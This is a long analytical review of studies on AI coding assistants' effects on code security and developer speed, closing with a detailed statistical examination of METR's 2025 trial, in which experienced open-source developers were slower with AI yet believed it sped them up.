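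People without an assistant also do well when a safe example is easy to find. In the study by Oh and colleagues, four of the developers without a tool started their encryption code from the same web page, which used a secure method, and all four submitted secure encryption. A developer who asks an assistant instead is worse off if its answer is less secure than that page.

The Copilot study fits this explanation less well. Its transaction task involved file paths, as the Stanford folder task did, but 4 of 10 solutions written with Copilot let an attacker reach files outside the permitted folder, compared with 7 of 8 written without it. With so few solutions and 12 types of flaw to compare, this difference could easily be due to chance.

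Autocomplete may be safer than an assistant in a separate window. Oh and colleagues compared two forms of assistant, and the developers who got completions wrote less insecure code than those who requested whole blocks. The completion group usually began by searching the web, and their tool made no suggestions when they pasted in finished code. However, that tool mostly filled in small pieces, whereas the autocomplete in *Lost at C* could suggest most of a short function. Autocomplete also doesn't make people selective. In the Copilot study, participants accepted 84% of suggestions and edited only about a fifth of those they accepted.

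Asare and colleagues consider the choice of tool the main difference between the studies. But if weaker models do more harm, the shopping-list study should have found more harm than the Stanford experiment, because it used the less powerful model, code-cushman-001. Copilot also changed over time. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* cites a 2023 repeat of the test without developers, in which the share of insecure suggestions fell from about 37% to 27%.

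Differences in what participants were told about security explain little of the disagreement. Perry and colleagues told participants at the start that the problems were security-related, while the students in *Lost at C* heard during recruitment that security was one of several things the researchers might measure. If such warnings led people to write more secure code, Perry and colleagues' participants should have done better than those in *Lost at C*.

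The remaining explanation is sample size. For a later experiment, *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (2026), Jost, Horstmann and colleagues calculated that they would need 159 people for an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect among three groups. None of the early studies had half that many. Their results also conflict less than their abstracts do. The Stanford estimate for all tasks combined ranges from serious harm to no effect, and *Lost at C*, which used a different measure, gives borderline evidence against an increase of more than 10%. An assistant that made code slightly less secure could have produced both results.

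The most likely explanation for the disagreement is a mix of chance and differences in task type, perhaps with some effect from the form of the assistant. A firmer answer would require an experiment that changed one of these things and kept the others the same.

### What participants believed

Only Perry and colleagues, at Stanford, and Asare and colleagues, who studied Copilot, asked people to rate the security of their own solutions. The Copilot study did not reproduce the Stanford pattern. On its harder task, people without Copilot were less confident in their code's security, and their code was also somewhat less secure. The ratings showed no clear trend on the easier task.

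Oh and colleagues instead asked people how well they understood their code. Developers were most confident on the database task, because they often worked with databases, and the group without an assistant was the most confident. Nine of the ten people in that group had written vulnerable code. Developers can evidently be confident about insecure code they wrote without AI, so a study of overconfidence needs a control group. Of these four studies, only the Stanford experiment suggests that an assistant increases overconfidence.

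### What a reader in 2024 could conclude

By late 2024, researchers broadly agreed that language models often wrote insecure code. Ji, Jun and colleagues (2024) agreed in *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code*, but warned that evaluating the security of such code is highly complex. Much of the evidence still came from tests without developers or a control group.

The experiments supported the conclusion that assistants often suggested vulnerable code and that developers often accepted it. That was a good reason to review AI-written code, especially for encryption, where the evidence of harm was strongest. But the experiments were too small and too different from one another to establish how much less secure assistants made code in general, or that they were harmless in C.

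The results were also aging quickly, since all four studies used Codex-era or similar models. Schneier ended his January 2024 post on the Stanford experiment by saying that the finding was true of "today's programmers using today's AI assistants", and that nobody knew what would be true in a few months.

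## 2022 to 2024: early speed trials and what participants believed

The early security experiments had conflicting results, but nearly all the early studies of speed reported gains. The most famous figure, that developers with an AI coding assistant need less than half the time, comes from one small task in 2022. Later studies found smaller gains or measured output instead of time. Many developers also said in surveys that they felt more productive, and companies treated this as further evidence of gains.

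### A small web server

For *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues hired 95 programmers through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers. The researchers, from Microsoft, GitHub and MIT, ran the trial in May and June 2022, just before GitHub opened Copilot to everyone. The AI group used Copilot, and both groups could search the web.

Participants had to write a toy web server in JavaScript. The program had to read a request such as `GET /index.html HTTP/1.1` and return the file or an error code, but it didn't have to handle a real network connection. Timing stopped when the code passed twelve automatic tests, which participants could read in advance. Pay ranged from $160 for finishing within half an hour to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

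The 35 people who finished in the AI group took 71 minutes on average, compared with 161 minutes for the 35 who finished in the control group, a reduction of 55.8% (confidence interval 21% to 89%). The paper describes this as "55.8% faster", but taking 55.8% less time means working more than twice as fast.

Part of the difference comes from four people in the control group who took over 300 minutes each. Peng and colleagues say the result holds without them, but dropping them would lower the control group's average to at most 143 minutes and the reduction to at most about 50%. The comparison also leaves out 10 people in the AI group and 15 in the control group who didn't finish, so the groups compared were not formed by random assignment alone.

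The trial gives good evidence that Copilot saved these freelancers a lot of time on this task, but much less evidence about other work. In a comment on Kokotajlo's *Linkpost* (2022), a forum post about the result, Erich Grunewald called the speedup a probable upper bound because web servers are a common exercise with many examples online. Becker and colleagues similarly argue that the models had probably seen a lot of similar code in training.

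Other early figures varied widely. A comment in the same thread quotes a July 2022 Google report that compared more than 10,000 employees who had AI autocomplete with a control group. The time between one build or test and the next fell by 6%. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) cites a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which the Copilot group completed tasks 42% faster.

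### What the freelancers estimated

After the task, Peng and colleagues asked the AI group how much Copilot had sped them up. They showed the control group a one-minute demonstration video and asked how much Copilot would have helped. Both groups estimated an average gain of 35%.

The AI group seems to have underestimated its speedup, the opposite of the error in METR's 2025 trial. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (2026) still repeats the finding that participants underestimated their gains.

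Although the freelancers appear to have underestimated the time saved, they may have been roughly right. Their average estimate of 35% is below the measured 55.8% but inside the trial's confidence interval. The paper describes the estimates as gains in productivity but compares them with a reduction in time. If participants meant that they got 35% more done per hour, that corresponds to only 26% less time, which is also inside the interval.

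It is more telling that the two groups gave the same average. People who had just used Copilot for an hour or so estimated the same gain as people who had only watched a video. This suggests that the estimates came largely from a general impression of the tool and not from the participants' own experience of the task. (Using Copilot did affect their opinion of it in another way. Asked for the highest monthly price at which they would want to hear about its release, the AI group said $27 on average and the control group $17.)

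If people estimate in this way, they will underestimate the speedup when an assistant helps a great deal and overestimate it when the assistant helps little or slows them down. The two trials fit this pattern. AI sped up the work in one and slowed it in the other, but participants in both estimated a moderate speedup. Two trials with differently worded questions can't establish the pattern, but they show that subtracting a fixed amount of optimism won't correct a self-report.

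### A longer task at Google

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, wanted a task closer to professional work. In the summer of 2024, they randomly assigned 96 Google software engineers to work with or without three AI features in the company's code editor: autocomplete, a tool that adapts pasted code to the code around it, and a box for requesting changes in plain English. The engineers had to add a logging service to an unfamiliar body of code, ten files with 474 lines in total, and update the tests. All of them normally had access to these features, so the control group had to switch them off.

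The AI group took 96 minutes on average, 16% less than the control group's 114. The researchers mainly analyzed the logarithms of the times, which gives very long sessions less weight. On that scale the AI group took about 25% less time, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.038).

By chance, the AI group contained more people who code for at least five hours a day (44% compared with 28%), and these people were generally faster. Adjusting for this and other differences in background gives the headline figure of 21% less time, with a confidence interval from 40% less to 3% more. The result is then no longer significant (p = 0.086), so the abstract's claim that AI "significantly shortened" the task is true only before the adjustment. A moderate speedup is the most likely explanation, but the trial can't rule out that AI made no difference.

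The tools at Google were two years newer than those in the Copilot trial, yet the estimated gain was less than half as large. Paradis and colleagues think the main reason is that they tested Google employees rather than freelancers with very mixed experience. The task may matter as much, because public examples would not have shown the engineers how to use Google's internal systems. The researchers do not report how much the engineers thought the tools sped them up, so this trial provides no evidence about a perception gap.

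### Counting output inside companies

Trials with a set task measure time well, but they last an hour or two and every participant does the same task. To study ordinary work, researchers used company records to count what developers produced.

The largest such study, *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* by Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), combines data on 4,867 developers from trials at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies randomly chose which developers or teams would get Copilot first. The trials ran between September 2022 and December 2023.

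Many of those who were offered Copilot didn't use it. At Microsoft, only 8.5% signed up in the first two weeks. The researchers therefore scaled up the difference between the groups to estimate the effect on people who took up the offer, which also scaled up the random error. For example, if half the AI group used Copilot and the whole group produced 13% more than the other group, the estimated effect on users would be 26%.

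| Change among Copilot users | Microsoft | Accenture | Manufacturer | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | +27% | +18% | +54% | +26% |
| Commits | +18% | −4% | – | +14% |
| Builds | +23% | +92% | – | +38% |
| Share of builds that succeeded | −1% | −17% | – | −6% |

The confidence interval for the 26% combined increase in pull requests runs from about 6% to 46%. The interval for commits, from −6% to 33%, includes zero. Cui and colleagues also describe a second trial at Accenture, which the company abandoned after laying off 42% of the participants. Copilot users in that trial made an estimated 39% fewer pull requests, but the estimate is so noisy that including it lowers the combined increase only to 21%.

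The rows for builds show how a count can go up without more work getting done. A build turns code into a program that can run. At Accenture, the number of builds nearly doubled while a smaller share succeeded. Cui and colleagues point out that developers may have been accepting suggestions and then building the program to check whether they worked. Pull requests are a better measure because each is supposed to be a finished piece of work, although developers can split them up. At Microsoft, reviewers approved a larger share of the pull requests, so there is no sign that the additional ones there were worse.

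Lines of code are even easier to inflate. *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) studied CodeFuse, an assistant that the Chinese company Ant Group introduced in September 2023. Programmers who had it wrote 55% more lines than similar programmers who did not. At most about a third of the increase was lines taken directly from the assistant. The researchers attribute the rest to time saved, but they did not measure time. Some of the increase may be wordier code, and some of it may not last. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment by Imai in which programmers using Copilot added more lines but later deleted more of them.

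Ant Group gave CodeFuse to two particular departments, and the researchers then looked for similar programmers elsewhere, so the study was not a randomized trial, though Becker and colleagues call it one. Anything else that changed in those two departments that autumn could have affected the result.

*The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation* (Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer, 2024) also did not use random assignment. Copilot at first supported Python but not R, a similar language for data analysis, so the researchers compared packages in the two languages. After Copilot's launch, contributions to Python packages rose by 37% relative to matched R packages. Maintenance and small improvements grew more than new features. Counting contributions treats them all as equal, although the researchers note that a small fix can be worth more than a new feature.

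Becker and colleagues summarize these three studies as showing gains of 14% to 51%, but their comparison table lists 26%, 37% and 55%. Developers with an assistant probably produced more code and more changes, but none of the studies can show how much time the assistants saved.

Several early studies also suggested that beginners gain the most. At Ant Group, for instance, the increase was significant only among programmers with a year of work experience or less. The Google trial found only weak evidence of the opposite.

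### Feeling productive

*Expectation vs. Experience* (Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman, 2022), a small experiment that came before the web server trial, found that people could like an assistant that didn't clearly save them time. The 24 participants, all but one of them students, each did two short Python tasks with a limit of 20 minutes per task. They used Copilot for one and Intellisense, an ordinary autocomplete tool that suggests one word or symbol at a time, for the other. Nineteen preferred Copilot, and 23 found it more helpful.

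Finished tasks took 9 minutes 18 seconds on average with Copilot and 10 minutes 23 seconds with Intellisense, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.53). These averages exclude the five people who failed to finish with Copilot and the two who failed to finish with Intellisense. If each failure counts as 20 minutes, both averages come to between 11 and 12 minutes. In three of the five Copilot failures, the tool had written incorrect code and the participant got stuck debugging it.

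The participants may have been right to prefer Copilot. They said it gave them a starting point and saved them from searching the web, and a tool can make work more pleasant without making it faster. But seven said it can save time.

In *Productivity Assessment of Neural Code Completion*, Ziegler, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2022) studied what perceived productivity depends on. The researchers, all at GitHub, emailed a survey to 17,420 people who were testing Copilot and matched 2,047 responses to the respondents' Copilot usage records. The survey contained twelve statements, including "I complete tasks faster when using GitHub Copilot" and others about frustration, fulfillment and mental effort. The researchers averaged each person's agreement with the statements to score perceived productivity.

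The acceptance rate, which is the share of Copilot's suggestions that a person accepted, correlated more strongly with how productive people felt than any other main usage measure. The correlation was only 0.24, so acceptance rate accounted for about 6% of the variation between people. On average, fewer than half of accepted suggestions were still unchanged after ten minutes, and the share left unchanged did not correlate with how productive people felt.

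Ziegler and colleagues propose that a flawed suggestion can still be a useful template. Summarizing another Copilot study, Henley notes that programmers often accepted a suggestion that wasn't quite right and then edited it. But the finding also fits a less favorable explanation, in which people remember the code appearing and give less weight to the time they spent repairing it. The survey didn't measure how long anything took, so its results can't show which explanation is right. Ziegler and colleagues warn that perceived productivity "is also not necessarily actual productivity".

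*Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) found that Copilot users accepted more suggestions as the months went by and called its results "strong evidence" that Copilot greatly affects productivity. It justified using the acceptance rate as a measure of productivity by citing surveys in which the rate correlated with how productive developers said they were. That correlation doesn't show that either the acceptance rate or the self-reports reflect time saved.

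A developer can accept all of an assistant's suggestions, save time on most of them, and still take longer overall. In an invented example, a developer needs four functions that would each take 10 minutes to write by hand. The assistant suggests all four within seconds, and the developer accepts them. Three are correct and take 3 minutes each to read and test. The fourth contains a subtle mistake that takes 35 minutes to find and fix. The work takes 44 minutes in total, 10% longer than the 40 minutes it would have taken without the assistant.

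Accepting a suggestion takes one keystroke, but most of the work comes later. *Robustness, Security, Privacy, Explainability, Efficiency, and Usability of Large Language Models* describes a study by Mozannar and colleagues in which programmers spent 34% of their time checking and editing Copilot's suggestions. A programmer who spends half an hour on a bug may not connect that time to the suggestion that introduced it.

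## 2025: the METR trial with experienced open-source developers

The early studies of speed either timed people on a task the researchers had set or counted what developers produced in their normal work. In July 2025, Becker and colleagues published a trial that timed developers on their normal work. They also asked the developers beforehand how much time AI would save them, and afterwards how much it had saved.

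### Sixteen developers and their tools

To find regular contributors to large open-source projects, the researchers searched GitHub for popular projects and wrote to active contributors. They also recruited through online forums and their own contacts. Fifty-one developers filled in a form, and the researchers kept about 20 who had done substantial work on their project and had time to take part. Several of these left early, and METR excluded one for repeatedly using AI on tasks where the rules forbade it, which left 16 developers.

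The developers knew their code very well, having worked on their project for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 commits to it. The projects include scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, and GHC, the main compiler for the programming language Haskell. The average project was about ten years old and had 1.1 million lines of code. Reviewers generally held new contributions to a high standard.

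METR paid the developers $150 an hour. A bonus for each finished task would have given them a reason to hurry, but the researchers feared that the developers would then also split up tasks or lower their standards.

Most developers received a subscription to Cursor Pro, and all had a short training session in which they practiced giving its agent instructions and undoing its changes. Before the trial, 93% had used language models, but only 44% had used Cursor. They did most of the work in February and March 2025 and mostly chose Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic models that were among the best available at the time.

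On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any AI tool, or none if they thought it wouldn't help. About 16% of the 44 recordings of such tasks that the researchers analyzed in detail show no prompt to an AI model. The trial therefore measures the effect of being allowed to use AI. This should not slow down developers who can tell when using it takes longer, which is partly why the result is surprising.

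### From the task list to the logged minutes

Each developer first listed at least ten tasks they wanted to do on their project, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature. METR asked them to break large tasks into pieces of two hours or less where possible. The developers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI.

One task was to fix the sentence-splitting function in stdlib, a JavaScript library. The function split "HAPPY BIRTHDAY!!!" into three sentences, two of which were single exclamation marks. The developer expected the fix to take an hour without AI and 45 minutes with it.

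Only then did METR flip its simulated coin, which ruled out AI for this task. The order matters because a developer who already knew the result might have adjusted the forecasts to fit. (METR assigned the first 25 tasks by a different random method. Leaving them out gives a slowdown of 20%.)

The developers then did their tasks in whatever order they liked and usually recorded their screens. When AI was not allowed, they could still use a search engine but had to turn off autocomplete tools based on language models, such as Copilot. They submitted the finished code as a pull request, which another developer usually reviewed, and made any changes the reviewer asked for.

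Finally, the developers reported how many minutes they actively worked on each task before review and how many after it. The stdlib fix needed no changes after review, so its total was 24 minutes, well under half the forecast.

Twenty-seven tasks had not been reviewed by the end of the study. For these, the researchers filled in the average time spent after review in the same condition, which was 15 minutes with AI allowed and 9 without. They also tested two extreme assumptions. They added an hour to each unreviewed task in one condition and nothing to those in the other, then did the reverse. The estimated slowdowns were 14% and 23%, so the missing reviews can't explain the slowdown.

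The final data cover 136 tasks where AI was allowed and 110 where it was not. Fair coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in ten. The number of tasks per developer also varied widely, with one developer completing 28 and another only two.

### The regression

The effect of AI, which Becker and colleagues call *S*, is the expected time with AI allowed divided by the expected time with AI disallowed, minus 1. The two observed averages give the raw figure of +34%. But some tasks take minutes and others take hours, so a few long tasks in one condition can move its average a great deal. The researchers' main estimate instead comes from a log-linear regression, which uses the forecasts to take account of how hard each task was:

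log(time) = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log(forecast without AI) + error

Here AI is 1 if the coin flip allowed AI and 0 if it didn't. The number *δ* describes how closely actual times follow the forecasts, *α* sets the general level, and the error term covers everything else that makes a task take more or less time than expected. The estimates of *α*, *β* and *δ* are the values that best fit the 246 tasks.

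Logarithms turn ratios into differences. Take two tasks with the same forecast and the same error, one with AI allowed and one without. Subtracting one equation from the other cancels everything except *β*:

log(time with AI) − log(time without AI) = *β*

The ratio of the two times is therefore *e*^*β*, and *S* = *e*^*β* − 1. Under this model, AI multiplies the time of every task by the same factor. The estimate of *β* is about 0.173, so *S* is about 0.19, a slowdown of 19%.

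The confidence interval comes from the same conversion. The standard error of *β*, a measure of its uncertainty, is about 0.08. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range for *β* of 0.016 to 0.330, which converts to +2% to +39%. The conversion makes the interval extend slightly further above 19% than below it.

Adjusting for forecasts does not bias the comparison, because the developers made them before the coin flip. It also removes a lot of noise, since a task forecast to take three hours will usually take longer than one forecast to take 20 minutes, with or without AI.

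### Why 34% becomes 19%

Becker and colleagues say the estimated slowdown drops from 34% to 19% because tasks in the AI-allowed condition were slightly harder. But the forecasts for those tasks were only 9% longer on average, and dividing 1.34 by 1.09 still leaves a slowdown of about 23%.

The rest of the drop comes from a change in the type of average, as Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, showed by reanalyzing METR's public data:

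| Slowdown | Without adjusting for forecasts | Adjusting for forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing ordinary averages | 34% | 24% |
| Comparing geometric means | 23% | 19% |

A regression on the logarithms of task times compares geometric means. The geometric mean of two task times is the square root of their product, and it gives less weight to very long tasks than the ordinary average does. Suppose two tasks take 20 and 80 minutes without AI, and two similar ones take 20 and 125 minutes with AI. The ordinary average rises by 45%, from 50 minutes to 72.5, while the geometric mean rises by 25%, from 40 minutes to 50.

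The two kinds of average would give the same result if AI lengthened every task by the same percentage and the remaining variation were equal in both conditions. The paper's appendix makes a similar assumption when it converts *β* into a ratio of expected times. In the data, however, times varied somewhat more when AI was allowed. Lijo calculates that this extra variation would raise a 19% slowdown to about 23%.

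The 19% figure best describes how much longer a typical task took, while 24% is closer to the increase in total hours and so is more useful for planning a budget. Both are estimates of a slowdown from the same data. METR also reported the 34% figure and highlighted the smallest of the four, so nothing suggests that the researchers picked a convenient number.

### How certain the slowdown is

The main confidence interval excludes zero by less than two percentage points, so the method used to calculate it matters. The 246 tasks came from only 16 developers. If AI slows some developers and helps others, tasks by the same person are not independent, and treating them as if they were can make the result look too certain.

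Becker and colleagues argue that their design doesn't necessarily need a correction, because they randomized tasks and did not draw the developers at random from a larger population. They tried several corrections anyway. Most gave similar intervals, but one that repeatedly resampled developers and then their tasks gave a somewhat wider interval.

Lijo used a stricter method, leaving out one developer at a time to see how much the estimate changed. The resulting interval, −0.2% to +42%, just includes zero, so the result is no longer statistically significant by the usual standard. But under either method, the plausible effects range from almost none to a large slowdown, and a substantial average speedup in this setting is very unlikely.

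The trial was also small for the effect it found. According to Lijo, an effect must be about 25% or larger for a study of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting it. An exact repeat could easily miss a true slowdown of 19%.

The average also hides differences between developers and between tasks. The researchers estimate that 75% of the developers were slower with AI, though the estimates for individuals are very imprecise. The effect on individual tasks is even less certain because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. By Lijo's calculation, the data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. AI could have saved a little time on most tasks and lost a lot on the rest. A developer who remembers AI saving an hour on a particular task may well be right.

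### What developers and experts expected

The developers predicted how long each task would take with and without AI. For the tasks that later allowed AI, their predictions averaged 116 minutes without it and 87 with it. For the other tasks, the averages were 106 and 82 minutes. Across all tasks, the total predicted time was 24% lower with AI.

The later estimate of 20% comes from the exit survey. An answer of 1.25 meant that AI made the developer 1.25 times as fast, so tasks took 20% less time (1 ÷ 1.25 = 0.8). The researchers weighted the answers by the number of tasks, so the developer who completed 28 tasks counted 14 times as much as the one who completed two. The exit interviews took place between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some developers may have forgotten details.

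Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts to predict the result while the trial was still running. Both groups read a detailed description of the developers, the projects and the tools. Most participants could earn up to $50 for an accurate prediction, and about a third could earn up to $100. On average, the economists predicted that AI would shorten task times by 39%, and the machine-learning experts predicted 38%.

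Those predictions were reasonable given the earlier evidence. The two best-known trials with a set task had found time savings of 56% and 21%, and the experts' average predictions fell about halfway between them.

Here is what each percentage would mean for a task that takes 60 minutes without AI:

| | Change in time | Time with AI allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% | 37 minutes |
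| Machine-learning experts' forecast | −38% | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | −24% | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% | 48 minutes |
| Measured | +19% | 71 minutes |

On a task that would take an hour without AI, a developer using AI would expect to finish in about 46 minutes, take about 71 (confidence interval 61 to 83), and later remember it as having taken about 48. They would believe that AI had saved them 12 minutes when it had added 11. This example applies averages to a single task, and real tasks varied widely around them.

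### What the developers got right

The developers were good at predicting which tasks would take longest, considering how often software tasks run into unexpected problems. The correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.64 on AI-allowed tasks, using their forecasts for working with AI, and 0.59 on AI-disallowed tasks, using their forecasts for working without it.

A correlation measures only whether tasks with longer forecasts tended to take longer. It would still be 1 if every task took exactly twice as long as predicted.

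On average, the developers seem to have been about right in predicting how long tasks would take without AI, but far too optimistic about how long they would take with it. The paper gives an average of 2.0 hours for all tasks, and in the raw data tasks took 34% longer when AI was allowed. Together, these figures imply averages of roughly 100 minutes when AI was not allowed and 135 minutes when it was. The developers had forecast 106 and 87 minutes.

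The researchers divided the tasks into three groups by how much time the developers had forecast AI would save. AI did not slow the developers down in the group with the largest forecast savings, at least 33%. The slowdown was greater in the groups where they had expected to save less. These groups are small, but the pattern suggests that the developers could partly tell where AI would be useful, while overestimating the benefit in all three groups.

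### The perception gap

In an article about how it presented the trial, METR (2025) says it considered titling the main chart "Developers Overestimate Speedup" to emphasize the gap between what developers believed and what the trial measured. METR thought the evidence for this gap was stronger than the evidence for the slowdown, and that the gap was more likely to appear in other settings.

The first of these claims is well supported. The estimate of *β* is about two standard errors from zero, the value for no effect, and about five from −0.22, the value for a 20% time saving. Even if AI had made no difference to the developers' speed, their estimate would have been 20 percentage points too optimistic. The comparison with −0.22 ignores the uncertainty in the developers' average answer, but the gap is much too large to depend on the method used to calculate the interval.

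METR nevertheless put the slowdown in the chart's title because it was confident that it had measured a real effect and worried about its own bias. Many of its researchers believed that AI was advancing quickly, and if they were overestimating AI, playing down the slowdown would have misled readers.

Whether the gap between developers' estimates and their measured speed would appear elsewhere is harder to assess. Sixteen people gave one answer each, and all of them were experts on their own projects. The freelancers in the 2022 Copilot trial, if anything, underestimated how much the tool sped them up. METR (2026), reporting on a survey of 349 technical workers, says it knows of no other study that combines a survey and a field experiment on the same people using the same measure. The METR trial is therefore good evidence that developers' estimates can be badly wrong, but weak evidence of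 how wrong they usually are.

### Why logged minutes are safer than remembered savings

The measured slowdown also rests on self-reports, since the developers logged their own minutes. But logging time doesn't require imagining the same work without AI, as estimating time saved does. A developer who correctly remembers that a task took 71 minutes can still get the saving wrong by imagining that it would otherwise have taken 90.

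Many errors in the logs also cancel out, because only an error that differs between the conditions can distort the result. If developers forget a tenth of their working time in both conditions, both averages fall by a tenth and their ratio stays the same. To produce a 19% slowdown if AI had no effect, developers would have to log 71 minutes for AI-allowed tasks that took 60, while logging the other tasks correctly.

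That kind of error is unlikely because the developers believed AI was making them faster. If this belief had influenced their logs, they would probably have reported too few minutes for the AI-allowed tasks, and the true slowdown would be larger than the measured one. Hourly pay gave them a reason to exaggerate their time, but it did so equally in both conditions.

Other people can also check the times developers logged, and Becker and colleagues found nearly the same slowdown using the screen recordings as using the logs. The recordings are incomplete, though, because many developers didn't record small changes after a review, and developers started and stopped the recordings themselves. For their detailed analysis of how developers spent their time, the researchers also discarded tasks where the log and the recording differed by more than 20%, so that analysis reveals little about how often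 large discrepancies occurred. Recordings also can't show what a developer would have done without AI.

Counterfactual questions can also be ambiguous. METR points out that a question about time saved could refer to the tasks people would have done without AI or to the tasks they actually did with it. With AI, people may do extra work they would otherwise have skipped, such as building a dashboard nobody really needed, and counting the hours it would have taken by hand exaggerates the benefit. The developers in the trial had fixed their task lists before the coin flip, which removed most of this ambiguity, but their estimates were still wrong.

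Logged minutes are reliable only when developers can tell which task they are working on. The trial allowed them to work on several tasks at a time, and they sometimes did. In its repeat trial, METR (2026) found that overlapping work became a more serious problem once developers ran several agents at once.

### How far the result reaches

Becker and colleagues say their evidence does not show that AI fails to speed up most software developers, since their participants and projects may not be typical. They make no claim about work other than software development. They also don't claim that AI failed to help these developers on every task, or that developers with much more experience of AI tools would be slower too.

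The slowdown probably depends a great deal on the setting. The researchers think the developers' deep knowledge of their projects and the projects' size both contributed to it. They say their results are consistent with large speedups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code. The tasks were also somewhat smaller than the developers' usual work, because the developers were asked to keep them under two hours, and they left out activities such as reviewing other people's code.

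Better use of the same models might have changed the result. Cursor typically had a model write only a few thousand tokens (pieces of words) per request. The researchers suggest that running many attempts and selecting the best, or training a model on a particular project, could have made the tools more useful.

The researchers were especially careful about predicting the future. In preliminary tests, autonomous agents based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core code for tasks on several of the trial's projects. The agents usually left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a developer would still have needed to finish the work. The researchers considered this immense progress compared with a year or two earlier, and wrote that if it continued, AI might soon speed up the same developers on the same projects.

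## Why the developers were slower and why they did not notice

Random assignment in the METR trial showed that tasks took longer when AI was allowed, but not why. Becker and colleagues looked for the reasons in screen recordings, ratings and interviews. They collected far less evidence on why the developers believed AI had saved them time.

### Where the time went

The researchers asked programmers familiar with Cursor's agent to watch 128 screen recordings, totaling 143 hours, and label what the developer was doing to within about ten seconds. The labels fell into 27 categories, such as reading code, writing a prompt and running tests. The researchers then discarded recordings that were faulty, showed forbidden AI use or didn't match the logged time. The remaining 84 hours came from 74 tasks, 44 with AI allowed and 30 with it forbidden, and made up about a sixth of the time developers spent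 on the trial's tasks.

With AI allowed, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up AI output and 4% waiting for it, and they also had to write prompts. They were also idle somewhat more often, with nothing happening on the screen.

AI lengthens a task when these additions take more time than it saves on coding and searching. If a task took 60 minutes without AI and 71 with it, the 71 minutes would include, at the average shares, about 6 minutes of reviewing and cleaning and 3 of waiting. Those 9 minutes would not account for the 11 extra minutes even if AI saved no coding time, so prompting, idling or other work must make up the rest.

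These shares may not hold for long tasks. The labelers labeled the shorter recordings first, and the recordings in the final analysis average 68 minutes, while the average task took two hours.

### Five likely causes

Becker and colleagues considered 21 factors that might have contributed to the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed, unclear or no evidence for the other ten.

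Unreliable output is the most direct of the five factors. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the changes that Cursor generated. Three-quarters said they read every line of the code they accepted, and 56% said they often made major changes to it. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI, then threw the result away and wrote the code by hand.

An invented example shows why the acceptance rate matters so much. Suppose a function takes 20 minutes to write by hand. Prompting the AI, waiting and checking the answer take 8 minutes. If the answer is good enough, the developer spends 5 more minutes fixing it, and otherwise writes the function by hand after all. With an acceptance rate of 44%, the average time is

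8 + 0.44 × 5 + 0.56 × 20 = 21.4 minutes,

which is slightly longer than never asking. At 70%, it would be 17.5 minutes.

Three other likely factors are that the developers knew their projects well, that the projects were large and old, and that much of the knowledge needed to change them was not written down. One developer compared the AI to a new contributor who puts edits in the wrong place. Another knew that a particular line had to stay because of an odd case involving older data, but the model had no access to that information.

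The evidence for familiarity is the most systematic. In the second half of the study, developers rated their experience with each type of task from 1 to 5 before the coin flip. AI slowed them down more on tasks where they rated their experience 4 or 5. Their comments fit this pattern. One developer who was new to Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares changes) thought that task would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said of code they maintained themselves that "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

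Developers also rated how much documentation they would need, and the paper reports a greater slowdown on tasks that needed little. But it classes ratings above 2 as high need, even though a rating of 3 meant that the developer could do the task from memory. This may be only a slip in the text, but it makes this comparison weaker support for the first.

The evidence that project size and unwritten knowledge slowed developers comes mainly from what developers told the researchers and from the contrast with earlier trials, which used small tasks and found speedups. The trial can't show how much each of the three factors contributed, because they tend to occur together. Someone who has worked on a big project for five years, for example, has usually learned a lot that nobody wrote down.

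The last likely factor is over-optimism about AI, which can explain why developers kept using it when they were free to stop. It can't be the whole cause of the slowdown, because something else must make the AI slow to work with. The evidence is also indirect, since the researchers showed that developers expected too much of AI but not that those expectations made them use it more.

Becker and colleagues warn readers not to rely heavily on any one of these comparisons. The trial has too few tasks to divide up in many ways, and among so many comparisons some will look striking by chance. In one of their checks, for example, the slowdown was 42% among developers who left no AI-disallowed task unfinished, but 21% among those who left no task of either kind unfinished.

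### Objections and replies

The most common objection is that 16 developers are too few. Each of them worked both with and without AI, so the trial gives better evidence that these developers were slower with AI than that other developers would be. More tasks from the same developers would not strengthen the evidence about others.

Critics also point out that only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The programmer Simon Willison suggested in a blog post that the trial by Becker and colleagues mainly showed how much people slow down while learning a tool that is hard to master. He noted that the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience was faster with AI.

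The trial offers some evidence against this. Developers who had used Cursor before were slowed down about as much as those who hadn't. Leaving out up to the first eight of each developer's AI-allowed tasks made no meaningful difference, and the slowdown did not clearly shrink over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. After publication, a second developer told the researchers that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. Including this developer, who was slower with AI, changes the estimate for the most experienced group from a speedup of about 25% to roughly zero.

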